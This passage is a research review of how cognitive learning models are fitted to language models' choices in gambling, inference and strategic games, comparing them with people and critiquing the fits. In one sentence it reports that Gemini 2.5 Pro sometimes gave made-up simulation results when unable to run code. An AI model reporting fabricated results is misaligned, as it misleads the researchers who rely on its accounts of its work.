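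### What happens to the other decks

When nobody draws from a deck, its expectation stays the same under the Rescorla-Wagner rule but drifts back to 0 under the decay rule. After five rounds of drawing from other decks, the expectation of −2.4 has risen to −0.79, so the agent's estimate of a bad deck gradually improves without any new evidence.

The decay rule also has no prediction error. It adds the whole value of each card to the deck's expectation, so the expectation depends on how often the agent has recently drawn from the deck as well as on what the deck paid. If a deck yields a value of 1 every round, its expectation climbs toward 1/(1 − κ), which is 5 in this example, whereas a Rescorla-Wagner expectation would stop at 1. *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation* objected in 2013 that decay rules therefore don't separate a habit of repeating choices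 from a preference for the best deck. Its model, which has a separate term for each, fitted people's choices better.

### Five language models and 120 people

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on three tasks. They also recruited 360 people in Xi'an, 120 for each task. The Iowa gambling task lasted 80 rounds, and the choice counts imply that each language model completed it 120 times. The prompt listed all earlier choices and outcomes and asked for a written reason before each choice.

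All five models scored higher than people, and their share of good choices rose 1.2 to 2.7 times as fast as people's. The estimates below are averages from a hierarchical fit of the decay model. The forgetting column is derived from κ.

| Agent | C or D in last ten rounds | ρ | λ | κ | Rounds until half is forgotten | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.41 |
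| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 5 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 96% | 0.82 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 7 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 12 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 53 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 0.84 | 1.87 | 0.98 | 31 | 0.52 |

Li and colleagues base their claim that the models learn this task in a non-human way largely on these parameters. They report that all five models had higher ρ, κ and c than people, and that all except GPT-4o had higher λ.

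Their equation implies that the language models weighed recent and past outcomes more evenly than people did, but they call κ a learning rate and write the opposite. With people's κ, an outcome from two draws ago on the same deck has at most half the weight of the latest one, while with DeepSeek-R1's κ it can have 96 per cent of that weight.

The language models may show slower forgetting only because they could reread every round, while people saw just the latest result and their running total. Showing people the full list of rounds, or hiding old rounds from the language models, would test this.

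A high κ could also come from repetition. Suppose an agent draws nine cards from deck D at +50 and then one at −200, and takes all amounts at face value. With κ at 0.71, the deck's value ends at −0.83 (in hundreds), below that of an untried deck. With κ at 0.98, it ends at 2.07. An agent that stays with deck D after the loss will therefore get a high κ, whether it remembers the nine good cards or just keeps choosing the same deck. The fitted model has no repetition term to separate the two.

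The significance tests make the differences in λ and c look clearer than they are. The tests compared ranks, and people's median λ was only 0.59, although their average was 1.10. Claude's λ therefore came out significantly higher even though its average, 1.17, was close to people's. Gemini's c also came out significantly higher, with an average almost identical to people's. Values of c are also hard to compare between agents with different κ. The expectation for a deck worth 1 every round climbs toward 3.4 with people's κ and toward 76 with Gemini's, so the same c makes Gemini favour the deck with the higher expectation much more consistently.

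The other two tasks add less to the claim about learning. In the Cambridge gambling task, players bet on where a coin is hidden and are shown the odds, so there is little to learn. People bet more when the odds were better, while the language models changed their bets much less. In the Wisconsin card sorting task, players work out a matching rule that changes without notice. The fitted model's parameter for how much of their attention players shift after a correct match averaged 0.9974 in people and 0.9997 in GPT-4o. Li and colleagues report this as an effect of nearly 19 standard deviations, although both shift almost all of their attention. The effect is so large only because the estimates hardly vary within each group, which is partly a result of hierarchical estimation.

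How fast a language model learns also depends on the program around it. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran small open models such as GPT-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B on the Iowa task with three program designs. One only listed past outcomes, one added brief reasoning before each choice, and one had the model write short lessons to itself and carry them forward. Over the first 40 rounds, the design with written lessons came closest to the human learning curve.

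### A pull toward neglected decks

*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a different cognitive model and a much larger human sample of 1,763 Chinese undergraduates. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview, with 48 runs per model both with and without instructions to reason step by step. Without those instructions, the two GLM models repeated themselves and did not adapt, so the researchers excluded these runs.

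Their cognitive model comes from Ligneul (2019), in *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task*. It encodes gains and losses separately, as v = gain^ρ − loss^ρ, and has no loss aversion. The expectations decay as before. The new part is an exploration weight E for each deck:

E ← 0 for the chosen deck

E ← E + g(φ − E) for the other three

The softmax then uses Q + E in place of Q. With a bonus φ of 2 and a growth rate g of 0.3, a deck's E is 0.6 after one round without being chosen, 1.02 after two and 1.31 after three. An agent guided only by E would visit the four decks in a fixed cycle. E depends only on how long ago the agent last chose a deck, so unlike an uncertainty bonus, it grows even for a deck the agent has sampled forty times. A negative φ makes the agent prefer familiar decks.

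Ligneul added this term because people cycle through the decks. In his data, 504 people chose four different decks in 11.1 per cent of four-card blocks, compared with 6.0 per cent when each person's choices were shuffled. His model fitted these data better than five others. It also fitted best for both people and language models in the comparison by Zhang, Hou and colleagues. However, *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns* (2025) notes that no single model of this task has consistently performed best.

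DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview earned more than the student sample as a whole, but not significantly more than the 48 students with the highest winnings (the "experts"). The language models had a higher ρ than the full sample and about the same ρ as the experts. They chose more consistently than both groups and had a lower κ.

### Agreement on value, disagreement on forgetting

Both studies found higher outcome sensitivity in language models than in people in general. This may reflect skill more than a non-human way of learning. With the classic payoffs and the average ρ and λ that Li and colleagues estimated for people, a card from bad deck B has an average value of 0.66 and one from good deck D has 0.58, because the curve shrinks the rare loss of 1,250. With Claude's estimates, the averages are −0.25 and 0.25. Good play in this task almost requires a fairly high ρ, and Ligneul found that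 ρ was the strongest predictor of people's performance. The expert comparison supports this reading, though the researchers picked the experts by their winnings, so some were probably lucky.

The exact size of the difference in ρ is also doubtful. When Ligneul simulated players with a decay model that included loss aversion, then refitted the model to the simulated data, the original and recovered values of ρ correlated at only 0.52. He attributes this to interference from λ and considers the task poorly suited to measuring loss aversion. He fitted each player separately, and a hierarchical fit may recover ρ more accurately.

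The two studies contradict each other on forgetting. Li and colleagues found that language models retain more than people, while Zhang, Hou and colleagues found that models retain less. Zhang, Hou and colleagues suggest that bodily feelings help people integrate past outcomes, but they measured choices, not bodily feelings, and a low κ has many possible causes.

The studies used different language models, and the second used a clinical version of the task in which the payoffs change as the player draws, so old outcomes may be less useful. The reversal could also come from the cognitive models. When someone returns to a deck that has cost them money, the simple decay model can explain it only as noise or as forgetting, which lowers κ. In the newer model, E can account for the return, and κ can stay high. People who cycle through the decks would then appear forgetful only under the decay model.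 This is only a guess, and Ligneul's own fits to young adults gave an average κ of just 0.55. Fitting both cognitive models to both datasets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Until then, neither result is a good basis for saying how well language models integrate past outcomes.

### A famous task

The Iowa task dates from 1994, and many papers describe which decks are good. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) warns that a language model may succeed on a published task only because it memorised the task in training.

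Both groups tried to prevent this. Li and colleagues turned the decks into treasure chests, changed the payoffs and rotated the order of the options. They also ran GPT-4o ten times on each of 19 variants, which included other sampling temperatures, rescaled points, medical and economic stories, and assigned personas. GPT-4o still favoured the two good decks, and still preferred deck D to deck C. Li and colleagues did not repeat this check on the other four language models. Zhang, Hou and colleagues replaced the deck letters with random three-letter strings and varied which string belonged to which deck.

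These controls make it unlikely that the language models remembered that C and D are the good decks, but they don't rule out memory of the task's lesson, that the options with smaller gains are better in the long run. The treasure-chest version still has four options, a loan of 2,000 and large rewards that come with larger penalties. A model that recognised this pattern would need a few rounds to see which chests give smaller gains, and would then improve quickly, so a steep learning curve could reflect either learning or recognition.

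*LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) offers a more direct test of familiarity. The test measures how well a language model predicts the words of the question itself, because a memorised text becomes easy to predict after the first few words. In Llama 1 7B, it clearly separated well-known reasoning puzzles from newly written versions. *Centaur* (2024), which presents a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, applied an earlier version of the test to its experiments and found no evidence of contamination.

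However, the test detects familiar wording. When Yax and colleagues trained a model only on the answers to some questions, its accuracy rose but the test did not detect the contamination. The test would probably also miss a model trained on descriptions of the Iowa task but not on a version with treasure chests. A better control would be to change the payoffs so that the options with larger gains are also better in the long run. A language model that learns from the outcomes should then choose those options, while one that relies on the published task should keep choosing the options with smaller gains.

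## Reasoning models and departures from Bayesian updating, 2026

The two studies of the Iowa task reached different conclusions about how much language models forget, and neither had a standard for how much they should forget. Another way of splitting behaviour into parts provides a standard by starting from Bayes' rule, which specifies exactly how far each piece of evidence should move a belief. It then adds a parameter for each way an agent can depart from the rule.

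Economists have long used this approach for people. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) uses a model that Grether published in 1980:

ln(posterior odds) = s × ln(likelihood ratio) + d × ln(prior odds)

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule is the case where s and d are both 1. An agent with s below 1 underreacts to new evidence, and one with d below 1 gives too little weight to what it believed before. An agent that applies the formula after every outcome with d = 0.9 gradually forgets earlier outcomes, because each outcome's weight falls by 10 per cent every time a new one arrives.

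The discount factor that Gupta and colleagues fitted to predictions of coin flips works in much the same way. They found a second departure in the starting belief. Before seeing any flips, all their models gave heads a higher probability than tails, and the models without instruction training mostly kept that probability between 60 and 80 per cent even when the prompt stated how biased the coin was. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, fitted discount factors below 1 to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, using die rolls and numbers drawn from a bell curve. But in both studies the source of the data changed halfway through, so a learner that allowed for a change would have been right to discount old evidence.

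### Four buttons and one guess

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, used a task where nothing changes during a game, so any forgetting is a mistake. They presented the work at ICML as *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, and it has also circulated as *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*.

Each game has four buttons, A to D. One shows red on 90 per cent of presses and green on the rest, while the other three show red half of the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, and up to three buttons are unavailable in any round. The player then guesses which button is biased. A correct guess earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100, but the presses earn nothing.

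A red multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one, relative to any other button, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so one green outweighs two reds. In a 15-round game that Guiomar and colleagues print in full, the outcomes were:

| Button | Reds | Greens | Product of the factors | Probability of being the biased one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.17 | 44% |
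| B | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 14% |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.76 | 29% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 14% |

The best guess is A, which was also the right answer, although C had shown more reds.

When a player in a bandit task picks the machine with the lower average, the choice alone doesn't show whether the player is exploring or has misjudged the machines. In this task, the final guess can't be exploration because nothing comes after it, so Guiomar and colleagues could measure two losses separately. Inference loss is how much more often a player would have won by always guessing the most probable button, given the evidence collected. Sampling loss is how far those ideal guesses would still fall short of the best possible score because the player had pressed less useful buttons.

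They found the best possible score by working backwards through all 490,314 possible tallies of reds and greens. An ideal player wins 41.7 per cent of two-round games, 83.4 per cent of 15-round games, and 67.8 per cent on average across all lengths. When sampling, it presses the available button that is currently most likely to be the biased one. With these probabilities, that button is also the most useful one to test, so the player needs no bonus for uncertainty. The rule can be slightly worse than optimal when the bias is weaker or fewer buttons are unavailable.

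### The fitted departures

The model keeps a running total of evidence for each button:

Hᵢ = Σ w × δ

The sum runs over the presses of button i, and δ is ln 1.8 = 0.59 for each red and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for each green. The weight w depends on a memory parameter k, which Guiomar and colleagues call β. If k is 0, every outcome has weight 1, as Bayes' rule requires. If k is positive, the agent is "forgetful", and an outcome from u rounds ago has weight exp(−ku). If k is negative, the agent is "stubborn", and the first outcome keeps its full weight while each later one counts for less than the one before it.

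Small values of k can matter in a long game. In the printed game, most of C's reds came early and A's came late. With k = 0, the totals are 0.15 for A and −0.28 for C. With k = −0.1, each outcome counts about 10 per cent less than the one before, and the totals become 0.28 for A and 0.72 for C, so the wrong guess becomes the most likely one.

The final guess follows a softmax:

P(guess i) = exp(β_f Hᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β_f Hⱼ + bⱼ)

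The inverse temperature β_f sets how sharp the final choice is, and bᵢ is a fixed preference for button i. With k = 0, β_f = 1 and no button preferences, these probabilities equal the Bayesian ones, and the agent would guess A in 44 per cent of games like the one above.

The presses follow a similar rule with extra terms:

| Parameter | Step | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, k | Updating | Whether early or late outcomes count for more |
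| Sampling gain, m | Selection of presses | How strongly presses come to follow the evidence during a game |
| Final sharpness, β_f | Selection of the guess | How strictly the guess follows the evidence |
| Choice bias, b | Selection of both | A fixed preference for some buttons |
| Inertia, ρ | Selection of presses | A tendency to press the last button again |
| Respect for availability, θ | Selection of presses | How strongly the agent avoids unavailable buttons |

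The inverse temperature for presses is m × n/T, where T is the number of rounds in the game and n is one more than the number of valid outcomes so far. Under this model, sampling therefore starts nearly random and follows the evidence more closely as the game goes on.

Value encoding plays little part in this task, because the outcomes are colours rather than amounts of money, and the stated probabilities determine how strongly each colour counts as evidence. But the fit assumes that the agent uses those weights. An agent that subtracts greens from reds would give a green the same weight as a red, when a green should count 2.7 times as much. The fitted model has no parameter for this mistake, so many of the resulting guesses would appear as noise.

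### What extended reasoning changed

Guiomar and colleagues had 46 people play 100 games each. They also tested 28 language models, eight of them at both low and high reasoning effort, which made 36 conditions with at least 1,400 games each. The newest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

People won about 61 per cent of their games, with a sampling loss of 1.5 percentage points and an inference loss of 5.8. The eight language models at low reasoning effort had an average sampling loss of 8.0 points and an average inference loss of 13.9. High reasoning effort cut sampling loss by 3.0 points, a little over a third, and inference loss by 10.9 points, nearly four fifths.

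The amount of text doesn't seem to explain the difference. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press and 2,000 to 5,000 before the guess.

In this table of fitted parameters, arrows lead from low to high effort:

| Agent | Memory k | Sampling gain m | Final sharpness β_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.08 | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.10 → −0.02 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 1.23 → 1.99 |
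| GPT-5 | −0.04 → −0.01 | 0.15 → 0.63 | 0.67 → 2.06 |
| Grok 3 mini | −0.01 → 0.01 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 1.71 → 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 → −0.06 | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 1.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.07 → −0.04 | 0.51 → 0.79 | 0.54 → 1.61 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.22 → −0.02 | 0.31 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 1.88 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.09 → −0.01 | 0.42 → 0.60 | 1.18 → 1.61 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2.34 → −0.05 | 2.04 → 0.45 | 0.25 → 1.60 |
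| Ideal agent | 0.00 | 3.76 | 10.51 |

High effort raised β_f to about the human level in all eight models. It also brought k close to zero in every model except Grok 3 mini, where it was already close to zero. The reasoning models' memory is closer to the ideal than people's. People's k of 0.08 means that by the end of a 15-round game, the first outcome has only about a third of the weight of the last. In sampling, however, people's presses still follow the evidence more than twice as strongly as the models' do.

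Some of that gap could come from a difference in how people and models entered their choices. People used a graphical interface that blocked unavailable buttons, whereas a language model could name one and waste the round. This can't be the main reason, because GPT-5 at high effort has such a high θ that it should almost never name an unavailable button, and its sampling loss is still 6.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort came closest to people, and its sampling loss of 2.8 points is not significantly worse than theirs.

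Guiomar and colleagues also compare the models with the top quarter of participants, who won about 68 per cent of their games. That group is a doubtful standard for skill, because each person played only 100 games. If all 46 participants had a true win rate of 61 per cent, the top quarter would still average about 67 per cent by luck. The best participant scored around 77 per cent, well above the average ceiling of 67.8 per cent.

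The clearest sign that reasoning helps models use evidence comes from their success rates, which can be compared without fitting a model. At high reasoning effort, the success rate was on average 40.0 percentage points higher in 15-round games than in two-round games, close to the 41.7-point gain of an ideal player. Most models that had to answer with a single token hardly improved with more evidence. Centaur was among them, even though it was trained on human choices.

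Among 19 open models, the training regime explained 86 per cent of the variance in success and the number of parameters only 9 per cent. But the regimes also differed in how much the models could write. "Base" models could write one token, those that reasoned despite the instructions up to 500, and reasoning models many more. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of training from the effect of being allowed to write more. Evidence on size from other tasks is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models in five families update their stated probabilities more consistently with the theorem, whereas Gupta and colleagues found no benefit from size in coin-flip predictions by the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

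### How far to trust the fits

Guiomar and colleagues tested their model on games left out of the fitting. In every condition, it predicted choices better than a baseline that used only how often the agent picked each button. The average improvement in log-likelihood per game was 6.5 for people and between 2.3 and 7.8 for the language models.

This baseline is easy to beat. If it doesn't account for which buttons are available, a model that does would gain about 0.77 per round from that alone when predicting an agent that picks evenly among the available buttons, assuming each button is available half the time. Over an average game of 8.5 rounds, that adds up to 6.5, the entire improvement for people. The smaller version of Centaur reached 6.2 with a β_f of 0.006, so its final guesses hardly depended on the evidence. A better baseline would use the available buttons and the last press but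 not the colours.

The simulation check is more informative. Guiomar and colleagues found that the fitted models, when simulated on the task, reproduced the main features of the behaviour, including the ranking by success and the split between sampling and inference loss. However, at least one condition doesn't seem to match. For gpt-oss-20b at low effort, a k of −2.34 gives the second outcome a tenth of the weight of the first and later ones almost none. With a β_f of 0.25, the fitted model would guess correctly in about 26 per cent of games, hardly better than chance, whereas the reported losses put the actual rate at about 46 per cent.

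The likely cause is that the same k has to fit both the presses and the guess. An average game contains 8.5 presses and one guess, so the presses largely determine k, even if it suits the guess badly. Estimates of k are also imprecise for any agent that chooses nearly at random. When β_f is close to zero, the evidence totals barely affect the guess, so k can take nearly any value without changing the fit to the guess. If m is also small, the presses provide little information about k either. The three conditions with the most stubborn memory, gpt-oss-20b at low effort and two Apertus models, all have a β_f of 0.25 or less. They also have the three highest sampling gains (m) of any language model, which suggests that the fit raised m to offset the reduced weight of later outcomes.

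To test recovery, Guiomar and colleagues simulated every agent from its fitted parameters and refitted the model 15 times. This test can't reveal a term that is missing or has the wrong form, but fitting the ideal agent can, because its rule is known. Its fitted k is correctly zero, but its fitted inertia is 0.65 even though it has no tendency to repeat itself. It returns to a button after an early red because that button is now the best candidate. In the model, early presses hardly follow the evidence, so the fit attributes these returns to inertia. Fitted inertia in language models may have the same source. The fit also restricted ρ to values of at least 0.05, and 11 of the 36 language-model conditions were exactly at that limit, so some of those models may actually have tended to switch.

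### Activations in gpt-oss-20b

Guiomar and colleagues then looked for these quantities in the activations of gpt-oss-20b. They recorded activations in all 24 layers during 50 games at each effort level, averaged them over the last five tokens of the reasoning in each round, and trained linear probes to predict which button the model would choose. Probes trained at one effort level failed at the other, so the researchers conclude that the model represents choices differently at the two levels.

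To look more closely at layer 1, they averaged the activations for each choice to get a typical point for each button. They then tracked the activations through the printed 15-round game. At high effort, the activations moved from near C to near A as evidence for A built up. At low effort, the activations stayed near C, and the model guessed C. The fitted evidence totals show the same pattern.

This is a correlation, and the trajectory comes from a single game. The probes also predicted the choice rather than k or the evidence totals. Layer 1 is a strange place to look for an accumulated belief, because activations that early still largely reflect the tokens themselves, and the last few tokens of the reasoning often include the answer. In this game, the low-effort reasoning ended with "Return C" and the high-effort reasoning with "the answer is 'A'". A probe could therefore predict the choice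 by decoding the letter, then fail at the other effort level because the final wording differs. As with gemma-7b, recording activations at the tokens where the outcomes appear would be a better test.

### Counting the evidence in writing

The written reasoning for the printed game shows how gpt-oss-20b reached its answers. At low effort it wrote only that C had been red twice and was therefore probably biased, which overlooks five of the seven presses of C. This looks like the stubborn memory in the fit. At high effort it listed all 15 rounds, counted the reds for each button and compared the shares, which were 75 per cent for A and 71 per cent for C.

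Such a tally counts every outcome equally, so its k is exactly zero. The fitted k at high effort, −0.05, would put C slightly ahead of A in this game, and the fitted model favours A only because it also includes a preference for that letter. The parameters describe an average over many games, so a mismatch in one game doesn't refute the fit. But it does show that the fitted account of a choice may be very different from how the language model reached it.

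Comparing shares also differs from applying Bayes' rule, because a share averages the evidence that Bayes' rule adds up. Suppose one button has shown a single red and another nine reds and one green. The first has the higher share, 100 per cent against 90, but the evidence for the second is 22 times as strong. Even if an agent had a perfect memory and compared shares with complete consistency, the fitted model would treat some of its guesses as noise and return a finite β_f. Refitting the model with shares in place of evidence totals would show how much of the remaining inference loss comes from comparing shares.

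Averaging could also explain a result in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026). When language models judged a criminal case, their probability of conviction fell sharply if weak evidence followed strong evidence. Large models' judgements correlated moderately with Bayesian ones, but still depended on the order of the evidence even when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule. Forgetting would produce a similar drop, so the result doesn't show which of the two caused it.

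Newer models often write out Bayes' rule when the prompt contains all the numbers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) described an invented laboratory to language models, with eight classes of protein and six experiments, and gave them the starting probabilities and the exact probability of each result. Without reasoning, the models put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an ideal learner did. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal learner. The models set up the likelihoods correctly, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic.

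In a harder version, the likelihoods had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation, but when it could not run one, it sometimes reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again came close to the ideal. An updating parameter fitted to those answers would describe the model's program, and reading the program would be a better way to find out how the updating works.

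Guiomar and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of how it reached its answer. Researchers could test this in the four-button task by changing one entry in the model's written tally, so that A has two reds out of four rather than three, and letting the model continue. If the guess moves to C, the model is using the tally. If it stays with A, the model may be drawing on the original record, which is still in the prompt.

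## Rival models and tests by simulation, 2025 to 2026

In the printed four-button game, gpt-oss-20b compared shares of reds, a strategy that the fitted equations didn't include. Model comparison could not have revealed this, because it only ranks the candidate models that researchers wrote. Some groups now run simulation checks on the winning model. Others use software to write the candidate models, or ask whether rewards in a prompt drive the improvement at all.

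### Centaur playing alone

Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on people's choices in experiments, predicts their next choices well. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also behaves like people when its prompt contains only its own earlier choices.

One task had two machines that paid out on 80 and 20 per cent of plays and swapped rates after 50 trials. The models had to predict the choices of 32 simulated Rescorla-Wagner learners with α = 0.5 and β = 2.5. A model that only repeats the last choice predicted them reasonably well, but when it made its own choices, it did not shift to the better machine after the swap. Wilson and Collins's example of a reversal task shows the same pattern.

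Centaur predicted the simulated choices better than the Llama model it was built from, but Llama's own choices reversed more like those of the simulated learners. Centaur's choices reversed less clearly. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it switched back and forth between the two. In the Horizon Task, which was in Centaur's training data, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a Rescorla-Wagner model did, but its own choices did not change with the number of choices left.

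These results show that a good prediction score is not enough, but they also give little support to hand-written models. The Rescorla-Wagner model was bound to reproduce the reversals because it had generated them. Its equations do not include the number of choices left, so its first free choice in the Horizon Task can't depend on that number, and it would fail the same check that Centaur failed.

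### DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 in the inspection game

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, applied the simulation check to learning models fitted to language models' behaviour. In the inspection game they used, an employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. Sixty-seven people and about 50 runs of each language model played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that predicts how the employee will react to it.

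One candidate model learned the values of working and shirking from the payoffs. Two others predicted the employer. "Fictitious play" tracks how often the employer inspects, and "influence play" also allows for the effect of the employee's choices on the employer. A reference model did no learning. The table compares each player with simulations of its best-fitting model:

| Player | Best-fitting model | Rounds worked, observed and simulated | Rounds with a switch, observed and simulated |
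|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 34% and 35% | 46% and 48% |
| DeepSeek | Value learning | 1% and 66% | 0.4% and 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Value learning | 5% and 59% | 4% and 9% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting the employer first | Influence play | 47% and 44% | 70% and 69% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% and 32% | 53% and 43% |

DeepSeek shirked in nearly every round, but the model fitted to its choices worked in two thirds of them. Because DeepSeek worked so rarely, its real runs barely constrained what the fitted model would do after a round of work. When the fitted model plays alone, it works occasionally, learns that working is rewarded, and works more often.

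This was not apparent from the fit, because DeepSeek's score implies that the value learner gave its actual choices a typical probability of about 0.95. Calculations from the published rates suggest two simpler rules, neither of which learns from payoffs. A rule that repeats the last choice on 99.6 per cent of rounds would score at most about 460 on the scale that Sohail and colleagues used, where lower is better and the value learner scored 708. A rule that shirks on 98.6 per cent of rounds, whatever has happened, would do worse, at about 1,100. But it would switch on about 3 per cent of rounds, so it should pass the simulation check, which allowed a difference of 5 percentage points. The shirking rule therefore reproduces these runs best, although the repeating rule predicts them best.

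Defenders of value learning can reply that a learning model has nothing to describe when an agent almost never changes its choice. The failure is weak evidence about players that do respond to payoffs. Where players varied their choices, the simulations mostly matched their behaviour. They matched people on work, switching and payoff, and matched GPT-4.1 on the same measures when the prompt asked it to predict the employer's move first. In that condition, however, GPT-4.1's choice followed from its stated prediction, which favoured models that assume players act on a prediction.

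The fitted parameters were also nearly identical across runs of the same language model, as expected from one network with one prompt. In people, a higher weight on one's own influence went with more switching and higher payoffs, which is evidence that the parameter measures something real. Sohail and colleagues consider such relationships interpretable only for people. Because the runs vary so little, researchers can't check a parameter by comparing them and would have to compare different models or prompts.

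### Models written by a search program

When researchers write the candidate models by hand, the right one may not be among them. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for models of how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. AlphaEvolve is a tool in which a language model writes and rewrites programs.

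The search starts from a short Python program that gives all three moves the same score. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a new version of one program, using a few earlier programs and their scores as context. A fitting routine estimates the new program's parameters from one part of the data and scores its predictions on the other. The best programs become starting points for further changes.

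Left to itself, such a search tends to produce ever longer programs. The BIC can't prevent this here, because every program has the same number of fitted parameters and the same amount of data. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues instead penalised Halstead effort, a measure from software engineering of how hard a program is to understand:

E = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂) × N log₂(η₁ + η₂)

Here η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of different operators and operands (variables and constants), N₂ is the total number of operands, and N is the total number of operators and operands. The line Q = Q + a × (r − Q) has four different operators, each used once, and five operands, three of them different, so its effort is about 84. Adding a repetition term, k × c, raises the effort to about 115. The researchers studied the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best, chosen from those with the best trade-offs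 between fit and effort.

In the human data, 411 people each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 bots with exploitable patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games against every bot. Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against bots with fixed strategies, mainly because they found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on.

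All the selected programs learn values from rewards and predict the opponent. To predict the opponent, the program for human players only counts how often the opponent has made each move. The Gemini programs count which move follows which, and the GPT 5.1 program uses an even larger table. For every player, the best program the search found predicted new games better than a hand-written model from game theory, and at least as well as a neural network.

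This is fairly good evidence for simple models, because the search could have written almost any program and it kept values that move toward recent rewards. The evidence isn't independent, though, because Gemini was trained on the literature on learning and the template already passes the reward to the program. The differences between programs also call for some caution, since one program describes the average of several hundred people, who may use different strategies, while another describes a single network. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 predict each other's data almost equally well, so the exact size of the opponent table is uncertain.

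Sohail and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same game. They played GPT-5 against opponents that reason zero, one or two steps ahead, and in the best of their hand-written models, GPT-5 also reasons several steps ahead. The program for GPT 5.1 only tracks the opponent's patterns. Sohail and colleagues used different opponents and much shorter blocks of 40 rounds, so both descriptions may be right. Fitting each study's winning model to the other study's data would be a good test.

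*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) identifies the more general problem that a search can return different programs with indistinguishable behaviour. A search can also exploit the scoring. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) note in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* that a program may fit well by using outcomes the player had not yet seen. Their system randomly changes later trials and rejects any program whose predictions for earlier trials then change. It also simplifies programs whose parameters are strongly correlated with each other or hardly differ between people.

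On a reversal task with three options, the search reached an average BIC of 70.6 on new participants, compared with 76.1 for a standard model with two learning rates. When the search started from that standard model, it reached only 74.5 on average, so starting from an existing model can limit the search. The system would need to be changed for use on language models, because it removes parameters that hardly differ between participants, and across runs of a single language model that could be nearly all of them.

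### Small networks and a richer memory

Another way to avoid hand-written equations is to train a very small neural network on an agent's choices and then study what it learned. *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) did this for eight datasets from people and animals. Networks with one to four units often predicted choices better than the best classical model. In one monkey, the value of an unrewarded option drifted toward the value of the other option instead of toward zero. An ordinary value-learning model with this drift added predicted choices nearly as well as the network.

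These networks need 500 to 3,000 trials from one individual before they outperform simple models, unless a larger network trained on many individuals guides them. Needing so many trials is a problem in human research, but researchers can collect thousands from a language model cheaply.

Ji-An and colleagues also found that a network trained by meta-reinforcement learning on a two-step choice task behaved much like a Bayesian learner. This makes it more plausible that Schubert and colleagues' trained networks were also roughly Bayesian, and that fitting constant learning rates produced at least part of the networks' apparent optimism.

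Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, tested the updating rule itself. They collected 617,871 choices from 862 people playing four machines with drifting payouts. Starting from the best hand-written value-learning model, they replaced its equations with neural networks and gave those networks more and more information:

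| Model | Choices predicted correctly in new participants |
|---|---|
| Best hand-written model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with any update of the old value and the reward | 60.8% |
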